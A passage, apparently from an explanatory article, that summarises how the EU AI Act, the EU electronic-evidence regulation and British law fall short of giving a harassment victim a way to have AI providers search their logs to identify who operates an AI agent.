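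The EU's AI Act will require companies that use systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The Act probably doesn't class a debt-collection agent as high-risk. If a system talks to people, the Act also requires its developer to design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require the developer to reveal who runs the system.

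A separate EU regulation on electronic evidence, adopted in 2023, lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a service provider in another. A judge or court has to approve orders for content. The authority must eventually inform the person whose data it obtained, and that person can challenge the order. These rules include most of the protections a tracing system needs. But the regulation is designed for data about particular people in particular criminal cases, so it is poorly suited to a search through thousands of sessions. It also doesn't help a victim whose complaint isn't a criminal matter.

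Britain has no specific regime for AI conversations, according to Melissa Hall, a Scottish lawyer quoted by TechRadar. None of these laws gives the woman a right to have a provider search its logs for her harasser.
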